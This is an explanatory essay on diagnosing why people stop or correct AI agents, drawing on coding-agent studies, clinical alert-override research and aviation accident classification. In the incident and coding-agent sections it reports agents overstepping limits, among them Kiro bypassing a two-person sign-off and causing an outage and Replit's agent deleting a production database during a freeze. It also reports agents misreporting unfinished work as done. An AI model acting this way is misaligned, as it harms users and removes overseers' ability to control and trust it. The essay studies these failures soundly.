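# Finding the root cause when a human overrides an AI agent

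## Overrides and their possible causes

An AI agent consists of an AI model and the software that runs it, and it acts through tools, such as programs that search a database, run code or send a message. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and fill in web forms, usually with a person available to step in. An override occurs when that person stops the agent, rejects or corrects its work, or does the job instead. Root-cause analysis, an older practice from engineering and accident investigation, tries to find out why something went wrong so that people can fix the cause. Overrides give investigators little evidence to start from, because the log usually records that someone stepped in and when, but often very little about why.

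### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system that can use tools to take actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to reason with some autonomy and work towards goals that a user has set.

The model is only one part of the system. It runs inside a harness, the software that builds its prompts, keeps its memory and passes on its tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and model together, so behaviour that seems to come from the model may come from the harness. The environment is whatever the tools read or change, including databases, accounts, websites and permissions. The specification is everything people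 have told the agent to do, from the company's standing rules to the current request.

The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and human inputs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and what the environment returns. A trace is distinct from the outcome. In the Anthropic guide's example, a trace can end with the message that a flight is booked while the airline's database holds no reservation.

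### The duplicate order

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop has three orders for the same kettle. Order 101 is going to her own address. Order 102 was too, until she redirected it to her sister as a present at ten in the morning. Order 103, placed at noon, is an accidental repeat of 101. She writes to the shop, and a supervisor tells the customer-service agent to cancel "the duplicate order". The agent's lookup tool returns the list as it stood at nine o'clock, which shows only 101 and 102, both for the same kettle and going to the same address. The agent picks 102 and is about to cancel it when the supervisor, who has the live order page open, stops the agent.

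Pressing stop in mid-task is an interruption. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compares 22 agentic systems, distinguishes this from a takeover, in which the person assumes control of the environment or of steps in the agent's work. It adds that a stop button does not determine what happens to actions already under way. The system might abort at once, finish the current step or roll back. If the cancellation had gone out a second before the supervisor pressed stop, the log would show an override even though the sister still would not receive the kettle.

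The supervisor could also have refused permission for "cancel order 102", since many harnesses hold an action until a person approves it. A correction gives the agent something to do instead ("103, not 102"), while a rejection only turns the work down. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions, labels corrections, rejections and failure reports separately; in a failure report, the user says that something does not work. Even a correction, the most informative of these, gives the right order but doesn't explain how the agent came to choose the wrong one.

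Takeovers can leave even less explanation. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing web tasks with an agent and measured how often they handed control back after stepping in. One group intervened rarely and late, and then usually kept control, often to finish the task themselves. A log of such a session shows the user's correct actions without any comment on what the agent did wrong.

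What the person could see matters as much as what they did when they overrode the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call. For example, a supervisor would approve "look up the orders, find the duplicate, cancel it" before the order number, 102, appears in a tool call.

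### Six causes for the same stop

Change one detail of the duplicate-order case at a time, and the supervisor's stop acquires a different cause and calls for a different repair.

| Cause | Definition | What changes in the example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | A wrong choice by the model, given its instructions and the information it had | The list is current and shows 103 as an exact repeat of 101. The agent picks 102 anyway. | Retrain or replace the model |
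| Specification fault | An instruction, rule or goal that is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or not what the person wanted | The list is current and the agent picks 103. The supervisor wanted 101 gone, because 103 will arrive sooner, but never wrote that. | Write clearer instructions |
| Harness fault | A fault in the software around the model | The tool returns the current list, but the harness puts a list saved at nine o'clock into the prompt. | Fix the harness |
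| Tool failure | A tool that returns a wrong result, an error or nothing, although the agent called it correctly | The order database is current, but a bug makes the lookup tool return an old copy. | Fix the tool |
| Environment defect | A fault in the agent's surroundings, such as wrong permissions or stale data | The tool works, but the database it reads stopped receiving updates at nine. | Restore the updates |
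| Mistaken supervisor | A person who overrides an agent that was right | The list is current and the agent picks 103. The supervisor, looking at a page loaded before noon, does not recognise the number and stops the agent. | Train the operator, or improve the display |

The model receives the same nine o'clock list whether the cause is the harness fault, the tool failure or the environment defect. Its messages could be identical in all three cases, so an investigator would need the harness logs, the tool's code or the state of the database to tell them apart.

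*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example from a benchmark, rather than from a live override. A user had asked an agent to schedule an event, invite a friend and rebook if the friend proposed another date. No reply came. A judge, a language model that reads a trace and labels what went wrong, first blamed the agent's model for giving up early, because the wait had lasted about three seconds. The judge then opened a configuration file and a console log, which showed that the time was simulated. The agent had waited the full period, and the test environment had delivered nothing. This evidence, which was outside the agent's trace, shifted the blame from the model to the environment.

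Another difficulty with stale data is that they look like good data. AgentRx, a failure-diagnosis benchmark by Barke and colleagues (2026) whose checklist Raj and colleagues reprint, applies the label "system failure" only to explicit signals such as a timeout or an unreachable service. The nine o'clock list produces no such signal, so it would not get that label.

Mundane faults like these are common. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects, recording each fault's type, symptom and root cause separately. Mismatched data formats accounted for 28% of the root causes and drifting software dependencies for 22%. Separating symptoms from causes is useful because a rejected login, for example, was often the result of code that mishandled expiring credentials. But the sample comes from bug reports and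 merged fixes, and the researchers filtered out user mistakes as noise, so it cannot show how often such faults lead to an override, compared with bad choices by the model or the operator.

Specification faults are harder to distinguish from model errors. In some cases, the fault is clearly in the specification. The Anthropic guide describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises, that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests assumed a particular one, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. In the duplicate-order case, though, the agent could have asked which of the two kettles to remove. The AgentRx checklist uses the label "underspecified user intent" when necessary information is missing from the evidence and the agent either went ahead without it or did not ask for it. The label therefore covers both a gap in the instruction, which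 better wording fixes, and a failure to ask about it, which training fixes.

An override can also have more than one cause. Suppose the stale list carries the heading "as of 09:00" and the agent overlooks it. Raj and colleagues tell their judge to find the first point at which the agent departs from what an ideal, cue-sensitive agent would have done, and an ideal agent would surely have noticed the heading. They also tell it that a bad tool or broken environment still counts as a non-model fault even if the agent also made a mistake. Under the second rule, the stale data remain the cause, and the overlooked heading is a contributing factor, a condition that made the failure more likely without being its main cause. This convention suits whoever has to repair the database, but a team training the model might reasonably want both labels.

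A plain model error isn't necessarily a stable trait of the model either. The same agent with the same list might pick 103 on the next run. Huo and colleagues warn that developers looking at a failure may be unable to tell a genuine defect from random variation in sampling or an effect of the environment.

The remaining possible cause is a mistake by the supervisor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists a correct understanding of the situation as one of the things an overseer needs, and includes harm from an incorrect intervention among the risks to weigh. In automated tests, the supervisor's role is filled by a grader, which is a test, program or model that decides whether the work succeeded, and graders make the same mistake. The Anthropic guide describes how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that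 gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

### Sequence, prevention and responsibility

People who ask for the root cause are usually asking three questions at once: what happened first, what would have prevented the failure, and who should be held responsible for it. The three answers differ in the version of the duplicate-order example with a defect in the environment, if we add a little more history.

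Say that maintenance staff paused the database updates at nine and forgot to restart them. The shop's managers had known for weeks that this database tended to lag, but had let the agent cancel orders without a confirmation screen because confirmations slowed the queue. At half past twelve the supervisor typed the instruction, and the agent read the old list and chose 102.

The first thing to go wrong that day was the pause in the updates. The trace begins three and a half hours later, with the supervisor's instruction, so an investigator who has only the trace will start too late. Raj and colleagues define the root cause as the first divergence from a correct run, and then assign the fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. That definition is workable for deciding which piece of software to repair, but the investigator still has to choose how far back to look. The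 managers made their decision before the pause, but the agent cancelled the right orders on all the days in between.

Restarting the updates would have saved the present, and so would a confirmation screen showing the delivery address or typing "103" in the instruction. Typing "103" was the easiest of these changes, and the supervisor could have made it, but they did nothing wrong by leaving the number out. Being able to prevent a failure is different from having started it. Developers can test whether a given change would have saved the order by rerunning the agent with only that change.

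Responsibility falls on people and organisations, and here the managers are the most responsible because they knew about the lag and removed the check. Their decision was not the first event of the day, it does not appear in the trace, and retraining the model would not change it.

Finding the cause of a real incident can also leave open who is responsible for it. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to repair a bug and had the same high-level permissions as the engineer it was working for. Kiro skipped the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems, and its change shut down a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Narrower access would probably have prevented the outage, but that does not settle whether the engineer, Kiro's developers or whoever set the access rules should answer to the people cut off, who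 had never dealt with the agent.

### Why overrides do not count failures

It is tempting to treat the number of overrides as the number of failures. The count errs in both directions.

Some overrides are precautions. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues sometimes stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially when a mistake would be hard to undo or when earlier errors had made them repeat the task. If a supervisor halts the cancellation to check the number, finds that 103 is right and lets the agent carry on, the log will contain an override that wasn't caused by a failure.

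Other overrides reflect a change in what the user wants. The customer may write again to say she wants to keep both kettles. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, sometimes interrupted it because they had changed the requirements mid-task, had received enough help to go on alone, or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of these calls for a repair, but they can be hard to distinguish from specification faults. Some of the web users had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and mentioned their preference only after watching the agent go against it. Even the user may not know whether the instruction was incomplete or the wish was new. Changed wishes are part of the reason Baumann and colleagues found interruptions or pushback on about half of the prompts in coding sessions that mostly ended well.

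Many failures are never overridden. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. Wang and colleagues, who analysed 695 incidents, conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how a company has deployed the agent as well as on the model. People have few chances to override an agent that reports only at the end of a task, however badly it works.

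People also fail to notice mistakes. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. These were chats rather than agent tasks, and most consisted of a single exchange; among longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. When the researchers gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible. The finding that most were still invisible is weaker than it sounds, because each new conversation ended with the model's answer and left the user no turn in which to complain.

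The number of overrides depends heavily on who is watching the agent. *A paradox of AI fluency*, a related study of chat users, found that 85.6% of the failures met by the least fluent users were invisible, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent, who pushed back more and had more recorded failures overall. Two shops could run the same customer-service agent and report very different numbers of overrides, and the shop with more might have them because its supervisors check details such as order numbers.

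## Why people stop or correct coding agents

Most of the evidence on why people override agents comes from programming, where agents were adopted early and the tools keep detailed logs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. It is unclear how far programmers' reasons apply to work such as customer service, where nobody can run a test to check the agent's work.

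### Interruptions of Claude Code

To find out why users interrupt Claude Code, Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and had Claude itself supply the reasons. Claude read each interruption along with the surrounding session, then grouped similar reasons together. The researchers merged some closely related groups and edited their names. These were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
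|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

The last three reasons, none of which requires a repair, together account for 19% of interruptions. Almost a third of interruptions fall outside this list.

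The largest group mixes causes that need different repairs. When a user provides missing technical context, the fault is a gap in the instructions, unless the agent could have looked the information up. A user who provides a correction is more likely to be responding to a model error. In the duplicate-order example, "cancel 101, because 103 will arrive sooner" and "103, not 102" would both belong to this group. The second group also mixes causes. An agent can hang because a tool never returns an answer, or do too much because the model misjudges when to stop. The two groups cover about half of all interruptions, but the published figures do not break either group down by cause.

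The labels are also one model's interpretation of what users meant. Privacy rules kept the researchers from manually inspecting the conversations, although they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. When someone presses stop and types nothing, Claude has little evidence of the reason. Claude was also explaining why people had stopped an agent built on its own family of models.

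Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, a turn being everything the agent does in response to one message. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. This doesn't mean that the agent failed experienced users more often. New users let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. A team that counted only interruptions would miss the many cases where new users override the agent by refusing permission.

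Claude Code also stops on its own. In 13% of those cases it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it lacked credentials or access. When the agent asks about a gap in its instructions or permissions in time, the gap does not lead to an override, so the reasons for interruptions will understate how common such gaps are.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they intervene. 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Fewer had stepped in because the agent was about to modify files it should not touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). These are shares of developers, who could each give several reasons, so they can't be compared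 with Anthropic's shares of interruptions.

The developers' own accounts have the same ambiguity, because "the agent misunderstood the task" could mean that it misread a clear request through carelessness or that it read a vague one reasonably. Among the developers who gave this reason, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. At least some of them seem to have traced the misunderstanding to an unclear request.

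### Corrections, rejections and failure reports

People object to a coding agent's work far more often after the agent has finished than while it is running. Baumann and colleagues' current version of SWE-chat, updated in September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its finished work in 45.7%.

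The three kinds of pushback are corrections, rejections and failure reports. Corrections are the broadest, since a person can correct an agent to supply missing context, clear up a misunderstanding, point out an error or change the requirements.

The judge's instructions list both "you changed the wrong file" and "actually, let's do X instead" as examples of corrections, although the first points to a model error and the second to a change of mind. Failure reports such as "I get a 404 now" are also ambiguous, because the error could come from bad code or from a server that someone forgot to restart.

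*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, defines pushback more narrowly. Its judge does not count a message as pushback if it adds information that the agent could not have had. SWE-chat would record a correction when the supervisor first mentions that order 103 will arrive sooner, but this judge would not count that as pushback. The narrower rule comes closer to separating specification faults from model errors, but applying it requires knowing what the agent could have found out, which may depend on files and permissions that the conversation doesn't show.

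The judge in SWE-chat was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model chosen partly for its low cost. On 100 messages for which two researchers had settled on the correct label (one of three kinds of pushback, or none), it chose that label 67% of the time. It distinguished pushback from ordinary messages 79% of the time. When the researchers independently labelled 90 of those messages, they agreed on the exact label for 89% and on whether the message was pushback for 94%. The judge also had instructions to favour pushback in uncertain cases if the message contained words such as "undo", "wrong" or "you missed". The figure of 45.7% could therefore be fairly inaccurate, though statisticians can correct such a figure if they know how often the judge misses pushback and how often it mislabels ordinary messages as pushback.

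The timing of interruptions also helps explain them. Some agents write a plan, then make a tool call to leave planning mode and start work. Baumann and colleagues found that this call was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions, although it makes up only 0.1% of tool calls. These users stopped the agent before it had changed any code, so they objected to its plan, or perhaps to their own request once they saw it spelled out.

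The user's next action can help distinguish these causes. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory document), but the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A user who thought the request had been unclear would probably have reworded it, so the repetition is some evidence of a model error.

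### Causes in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to assign causes to such episodes. It covers 20,574 sessions, of which 14,789 were saved to public repositories by developers using a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Some sessions took place in code editors and others on the command line, where people tend to hand over larger pieces of work.

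The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as any breakdown between developer and agent that shows up in the conversation as a correction or pushback. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for most of the reading, in three passes.

In the first pass, extraction, the model read each session in full, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It wrote one record for each breakdown, with a description and quotations from the conversation, for a total of 29,896 records.

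When the researchers read 100 of the extracted records, they found many false alarms, so they added a validation pass in which the model decided whether the quotations in each record supported its description. It kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%. The reasons for the rejections show how easily a judge can blame an agent without grounds. In 36% of the rejected records, the extracting model had claimed that the agent failed to do something it may have done through tool calls or file edits missing from the chat log. In another 39%, the developer had not objected, and the model was applying its own idea of how an agent should behave. In a further 13%, the session had ended before the agent could finish.

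This second pass seems to have worked well. Two annotators checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. When the researchers removed the list of typical false alarms from the validation prompt, the model kept many more records, but 27 of the 30 they checked by hand were false positives.

In the third pass, the model coded each remaining episode on four axes: the symptom (what the agent did), the cause, the outcome (how much damage resulted) and the resolution (whether anyone fixed the problem, and who). Two researchers had developed the labels for symptoms and causes over three rounds, starting with 100 episodes that they coded independently. The most common symptom was the violation of a constraint that the developer had stated, in 38% of episodes. The causes were as follows:

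| Cause | Meaning | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent did not follow a clear instruction, and nothing more specific explains why | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified instruction | The request was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and the agent filled the gap wrongly | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
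| Premature action | The agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Scope overreach | The agent knew what the developer wanted and did more | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Context loss | The agent's work conflicts with something settled earlier in the conversation | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Default-driven override | The agent's usual habits prevailed over a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

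The shares add up to more than 100% because 6% of episodes were assigned two causes. In a typical case of an underspecified instruction, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled down. The developer had apparently expected page-by-page navigation and asked how to get to the next page.

The researchers' list has no class for tool failures, environment defects, harness faults or developers who were wrong to object. Their share is therefore zero by design, and the table can't be evidence that they are rare. The same gap weakens the table's apparent finding that models are to blame for most overrides and instructions for about one in seven.

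The judge had to put episodes with those causes under one of the available labels. In one example, a developer asked for a deployment, and the agent joined two commands with a symbol that works in the Bash shell but not in the developer's version of PowerShell. The judge labelled this a default-driven override, which would be right if the agent's context showed which shell it was using. If the harness had left that out, harness fault would be a better label. Context loss raises the same problem. The judge had to apply that label whether the agent forgot an earlier decision or failed to consult it, but a harness that trims old messages to save space could cause the same behaviour by removing the decision from the model's input.

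Some faults seem to come from the agent's environment. Tang and colleagues compared neighbouring sessions in the same repository and found that malformed commands and similar operational errors recurred in the next session about four times as often as expected by chance. No other symptom persisted as strongly. A lasting feature of the project, such as an unusual shell or a misleading path, would explain this better than an occasional bad choice by the model.

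The biggest category, "instruction-following failure", also needs care, because it describes what happened without explaining why the model ignored the instruction. The judge assigns it only after ruling out ambiguity, lost context, overreach and habit. The judge found direct evidence in the log for 94% of these attributions, but that is to be expected, since the log contains both the instruction and the action that broke it.

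Cause was also among the hardest things to label. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and chose exactly the same cause or causes in 65% of them, their lowest agreement on any axis. After they settled their differences, GPT-5.4 matched their answer on cause in 72% of cases. It scored lower only on the severity of the damage, at 64%. By comparison, the researchers agreed 92% of the time on whether the episode had visibly ended in a fix, and the model matched their final answer 96% of the time.

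A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.4 about the cause in 60% of episodes. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about each axis in a separate prompt instead of all together, it gave the same cause as before in only 61% of 500 episodes. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a judge has to decide what went wrong before it can say why.

Tang and colleagues argue that their overall distributions are more reliable than any single label because isolated mistakes are unlikely to change them much. This argument is reasonable if the mistakes are scattered, but weaker if the judge is biased toward certain labels, for instance if it chooses "instruction-following failure" whenever there is an explicit instruction.

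### What the logs leave out

All these counts depend on people typing something or pressing a button. A developer who dislikes a piece of code can also delete it and carry on, and the conversation will contain no trace of the override. Baumann and colleagues measured this by comparing the code that agents wrote with the code that developers finally committed (saved to the project's permanent history). They found that, in sessions where agents wrote at least some of the code, people deleted 29.8% of the agents' lines. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form.

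The cause of a deletion is even harder to infer than the cause of a rejection. The code may have been wrong, or it may have been a temporary script that was no longer needed. Silent overrides distort the comparison between causes. Tang and colleagues expect developers to complain openly about broken rules and unrequested changes, but to fix small coding errors in the editor without comment. If so, constraint violations outnumber faulty code in their data, by 38% to 18%, partly because developers are more likely to mention them.

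SWE-chat also omits any session whose output the user threw away entirely, because its logging tool stores each session along with the code that comes out of it. These sessions are probably among the worst failures. The average success score in SWE-chat, rated by a language model, is 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would drop to 66 if a tenth of all sessions had been abandoned with a score of zero, and to 51 if three tenths had.

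Even a complete conversation omits much of the project's state, such as the contents of its files and databases and the versions of its software. This is the main reason causes are labeled "cannot determine". That class accounts for about half of the cause labels where the agent wrote faulty code or misreported its own work, compared with just over a quarter of episodes overall. In one session, a developer asked for confirmation that a task was finished, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a column was missing from the database. The agent might never have created the column, or might have created it in a different copy of the database. Someone with a snapshot of the project could find out in minutes, and Tang and colleagues recommend that logging tools record such snapshots.

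In 91% of the episodes, the conversation also didn't show whether anybody had solved the problem, since people report failures more readily than they confirm successes. This makes causes harder to find, because a repair that works is good evidence about what was wrong.

### Reasons that people must give

An obvious remedy is to make people give a reason each time they override an agent. Hospitals have tried something similar for years. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, duplicate prescriptions and allergies, and a doctor who overrides a warning often has to choose a reason from a menu. The doctor is overriding a warning rather than an agent's work, but the record has the same purpose.

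Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two and a half years of such records from two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 4.23 million alerts, 95% of the total. The software required a reason, but one option on the menu was "no overridden reason selected", and doctors chose it 37.7% of the time. Another 43.4% of the time they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Doctors also typed 13,461 explanations, 68% of which were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

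Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the alerts these doctors overrode and considered 79% of the overrides appropriate. The software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered on the wards, most of them about duplicates, and people who face that many warnings will naturally pick whichever option closes the window fastest. Developers who push back on nearly half of an agent's turns might well treat a compulsory menu the same way.

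A plausible reason can also be untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared prescribers' stated reasons for overriding warnings with patients' charts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, so the results may not hold for those who override less. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". Among the overrides that the researchers considered medically appropriate, 121 had this reason, but the charts showed that the monitoring had happened in only 43 of them (35.5%). The prescribers may have intended to monitor every patient, but anyone relying on the stated reasons alone would have wrongly believed that all 121 were being monitored.

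The log can also be wrong in the other direction. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of similar software, points out that a doctor may override a warning and later act on it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering an ECG. The system still records the warning as overridden.

In the Harvard study, patients' charts were often more informative than the reasons prescribers chose from the menu. In 80 of the 496 cases, the prescriber chose "other" and left the explanation blank, although the software asked for one. Slight and colleagues read the notes for those patients and found a possible reason in 70 cases, most often that the patient had already been taking the two drugs together.

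## How aviation classifies the causes of incidents

For each accident, aviation authorities separately record the type of event, the order in which things happened, what investigators found, and which findings they consider causes. A team that reviews overrides of an AI agent often has a single "cause" label for all of this. The aviation schemes are also much older, and researchers have measured how consistently people apply one of them.

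### Four records of one accident

The standard list of event types comes from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government officials and industry leaders. ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) contains 36 types, most of which indicate little about causes. Leaving the runway counts as a "runway excursion" whether the pilot misjudged the landing or swerved on purpose to avoid a vehicle. A broken part counts as a component failure even if poor maintenance caused the break, and software errors belong to the same category.

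One accident can have several types. When an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, analysts record both events if the pilot could still have kept control, but only the failure if it made the aircraft uncontrollable. The same test would work for agents. In the duplicate-order example, an analyst would record only the stale data if the list was undated. If the list carried the heading "as of 09:00", the analyst would also record the agent's oversight.

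The rule for collision alarms is relevant to mistaken overrides. Aviation classifies a genuine alarm under near-collisions and a false alarm from faulty equipment as a component failure. A pilot may climb sharply in response to either, so the category depends on whether the alarm was right, not on what the pilot did.

ICAO's wider reporting scheme, ADREP, has further lists for events, phases of flight, and the organisations and people involved. ICAO also separates descriptive factors, which describe what happened, from explanatory factors, which explain why. In its *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines* (2024), Poland's aviation authority asks people to enter events in chronological order and warns that proper analysis is often impossible without the phase of flight.

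In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also states a probable cause. The table shows the different records for a Piper light aircraft that broke up in the air in September 2023. The first row is based on ICAO's definitions, and the others come from the NTSB's final report (2025).

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of occurrence | Wind shear or thunderstorm |
| Sequence of events | Encounter with a thunderstorm, then structural failure (the "defining event") |
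| Findings | The instructor's judgement, the thunderstorm, and a load beyond what the aircraft could bear |
| Probable cause | The flight instructor's decision to continue into a known area of thunderstorms |

The sequence of events does not include the probable cause. Someone who knew only the defining event might have looked for a weakness in the wing.

The NTSB lists contributing factors separately from causes, and they can matter just as much for prevention. In one accident, a pilot's seat probably slid backwards during take-off and the aircraft stalled. The NTSB gave these events as the cause and listed maintenance staff's failure to comply with a safety directive about the seat rails as a contributing factor. In another accident, which happened while a tug was moving a regional jet, the NTSB gave the cause as a lack of communication between the tug driver and a colleague walking beside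 the wing. It listed nearby lightning as a contributing factor because the ground crew had taken off their headsets in response. Both contributing factors came before the causes and largely explain them. To prevent a repeat of the tug accident, an airport would probably start with a way to communicate during storms.

### The four levels of HFACS

The probable cause of the Piper accident was a person's bad decision. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, estimate that human error plays a part in 70 to 80% of accidents. They compare stopping at "human error" as an explanation to telling patients that they are "sick". Their system, HFACS, divides human error into more useful categories. They developed it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents.

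HFACS builds on the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active and latent failures. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people such as pilots, and usually have immediate effects. Latent failures, which Reason later called latent conditions, can go unnoticed for weeks or longer before they affect a crew. The first level of HFACS covers active failures, and the other three cover latent ones.

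The first level, unsafe acts, consists of errors and violations. A skill-based error is a lapse in something people do without much thought, such as skipping an item on a checklist. In a decision error, the person carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. A perceptual error is a wrong response to a misleading impression, such as descending too low at night because dark ground makes the aircraft seem higher than it is. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule. If the violation is routine, supervisors have usually tolerated it, so the analyst has to find out who failed to enforce the rule.

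Preconditions, the second level, include fatigue, illness, overconfidence and poor coordination within the crew. The third level, supervision, covers managers who provide too little training or guidance, schedule crews in ways that create needless risk, leave a known problem uncorrected or break the rules themselves. The fourth level, organisational influences, covers budgets, equipment, company culture and working procedures. In the duplicate-order example, the managers' failure to deal with the lagging database belongs to the third level, and the pressure to keep the queue moving belongs to the fourth.

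### One crash, several labels

On 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and tried to fix the light. Someone, probably the captain, then leaned on the control column, which switched off the altitude hold. Nobody intended or noticed this override. The aircraft descended slowly and crashed in the Everglades, and 101 people died.

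The label for this crash depends on how far up an analyst goes:

| Level | Possible label | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error: the crew fixed their attention on the light | Train pilots to keep scanning their instruments |
| Preconditions | Poor crew coordination: nobody had the job of watching the altitude | Train crews to divide the work |
| Supervision | Inadequate supervision: the airline had not trained crews in coordination | Require that training |
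| Organisation | Resource management: the airline flew aircraft whose autopilot could drop the altitude hold almost unnoticed | Redesign the warning |

Shappell and Wiegmann give two of these labels. They call it a classic failure of attention when a crew is so absorbed by a burned-out light that it misses a fatal descent, and they later cite the Everglades crash by name as an example of poor coordination. The labels for supervision and organisation extend their scheme and would need evidence about the airline that the cockpit recordings could not supply.

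There is often less evidence about the higher levels. In January 1982, an airliner took off from Washington in icy conditions and crashed into the Potomac River after the captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concerns about the engine instruments. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that whoever paired the two pilots may have been equally responsible, but acknowledge that the accident report did not specifically address the question. An investigation's scope can also exclude the higher levels. According to NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide for agricultural pilots, the NTSB examines only actions and conditions directly related to the accident in its shortest investigations.

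The choice of categories also affects which causes an analyst can record. The 2000 version of HFACS had no precondition for badly designed equipment, so an analyst could trace an incident to the autopilot only through the airline's decisions about what to buy or repair. Later versions added categories for the physical and technological environment. Tang and colleagues' list of causes for coding agents has a similar gap for tool failures.

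### How often coders agree

In the largest test of HFACS, the coders had a relatively easy task. For *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) recruited 125 people who had just completed a two-day course. They classified 95 short descriptions of causes, taken from real accident reports in several industries, into 19 categories. On average, two coders chose the same level 84.8% of the time and the same category 68.7% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories.

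Some categories were much harder to apply than others. Agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.82 for the physical environment but only 0.46 for decision errors, which coders often confused with skill-based errors. In one description, a forklift driver underestimated a container's weight and tipped the forklift over. Of the coders, 73% called this a perceptual error, 20% a decision error and 7% a skill-based error. They couldn't tell from the description whether the driver misjudged the weight by eye or planned poorly, so more training might not have resolved the disagreement.

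When 59 of the coders repeated the task two weeks later, they chose the same category as before only 78.5% of the time. Scott Shappell, one of the developers of HFACS, was one of Ergai's advisers, but the results do not reflect well on the system.

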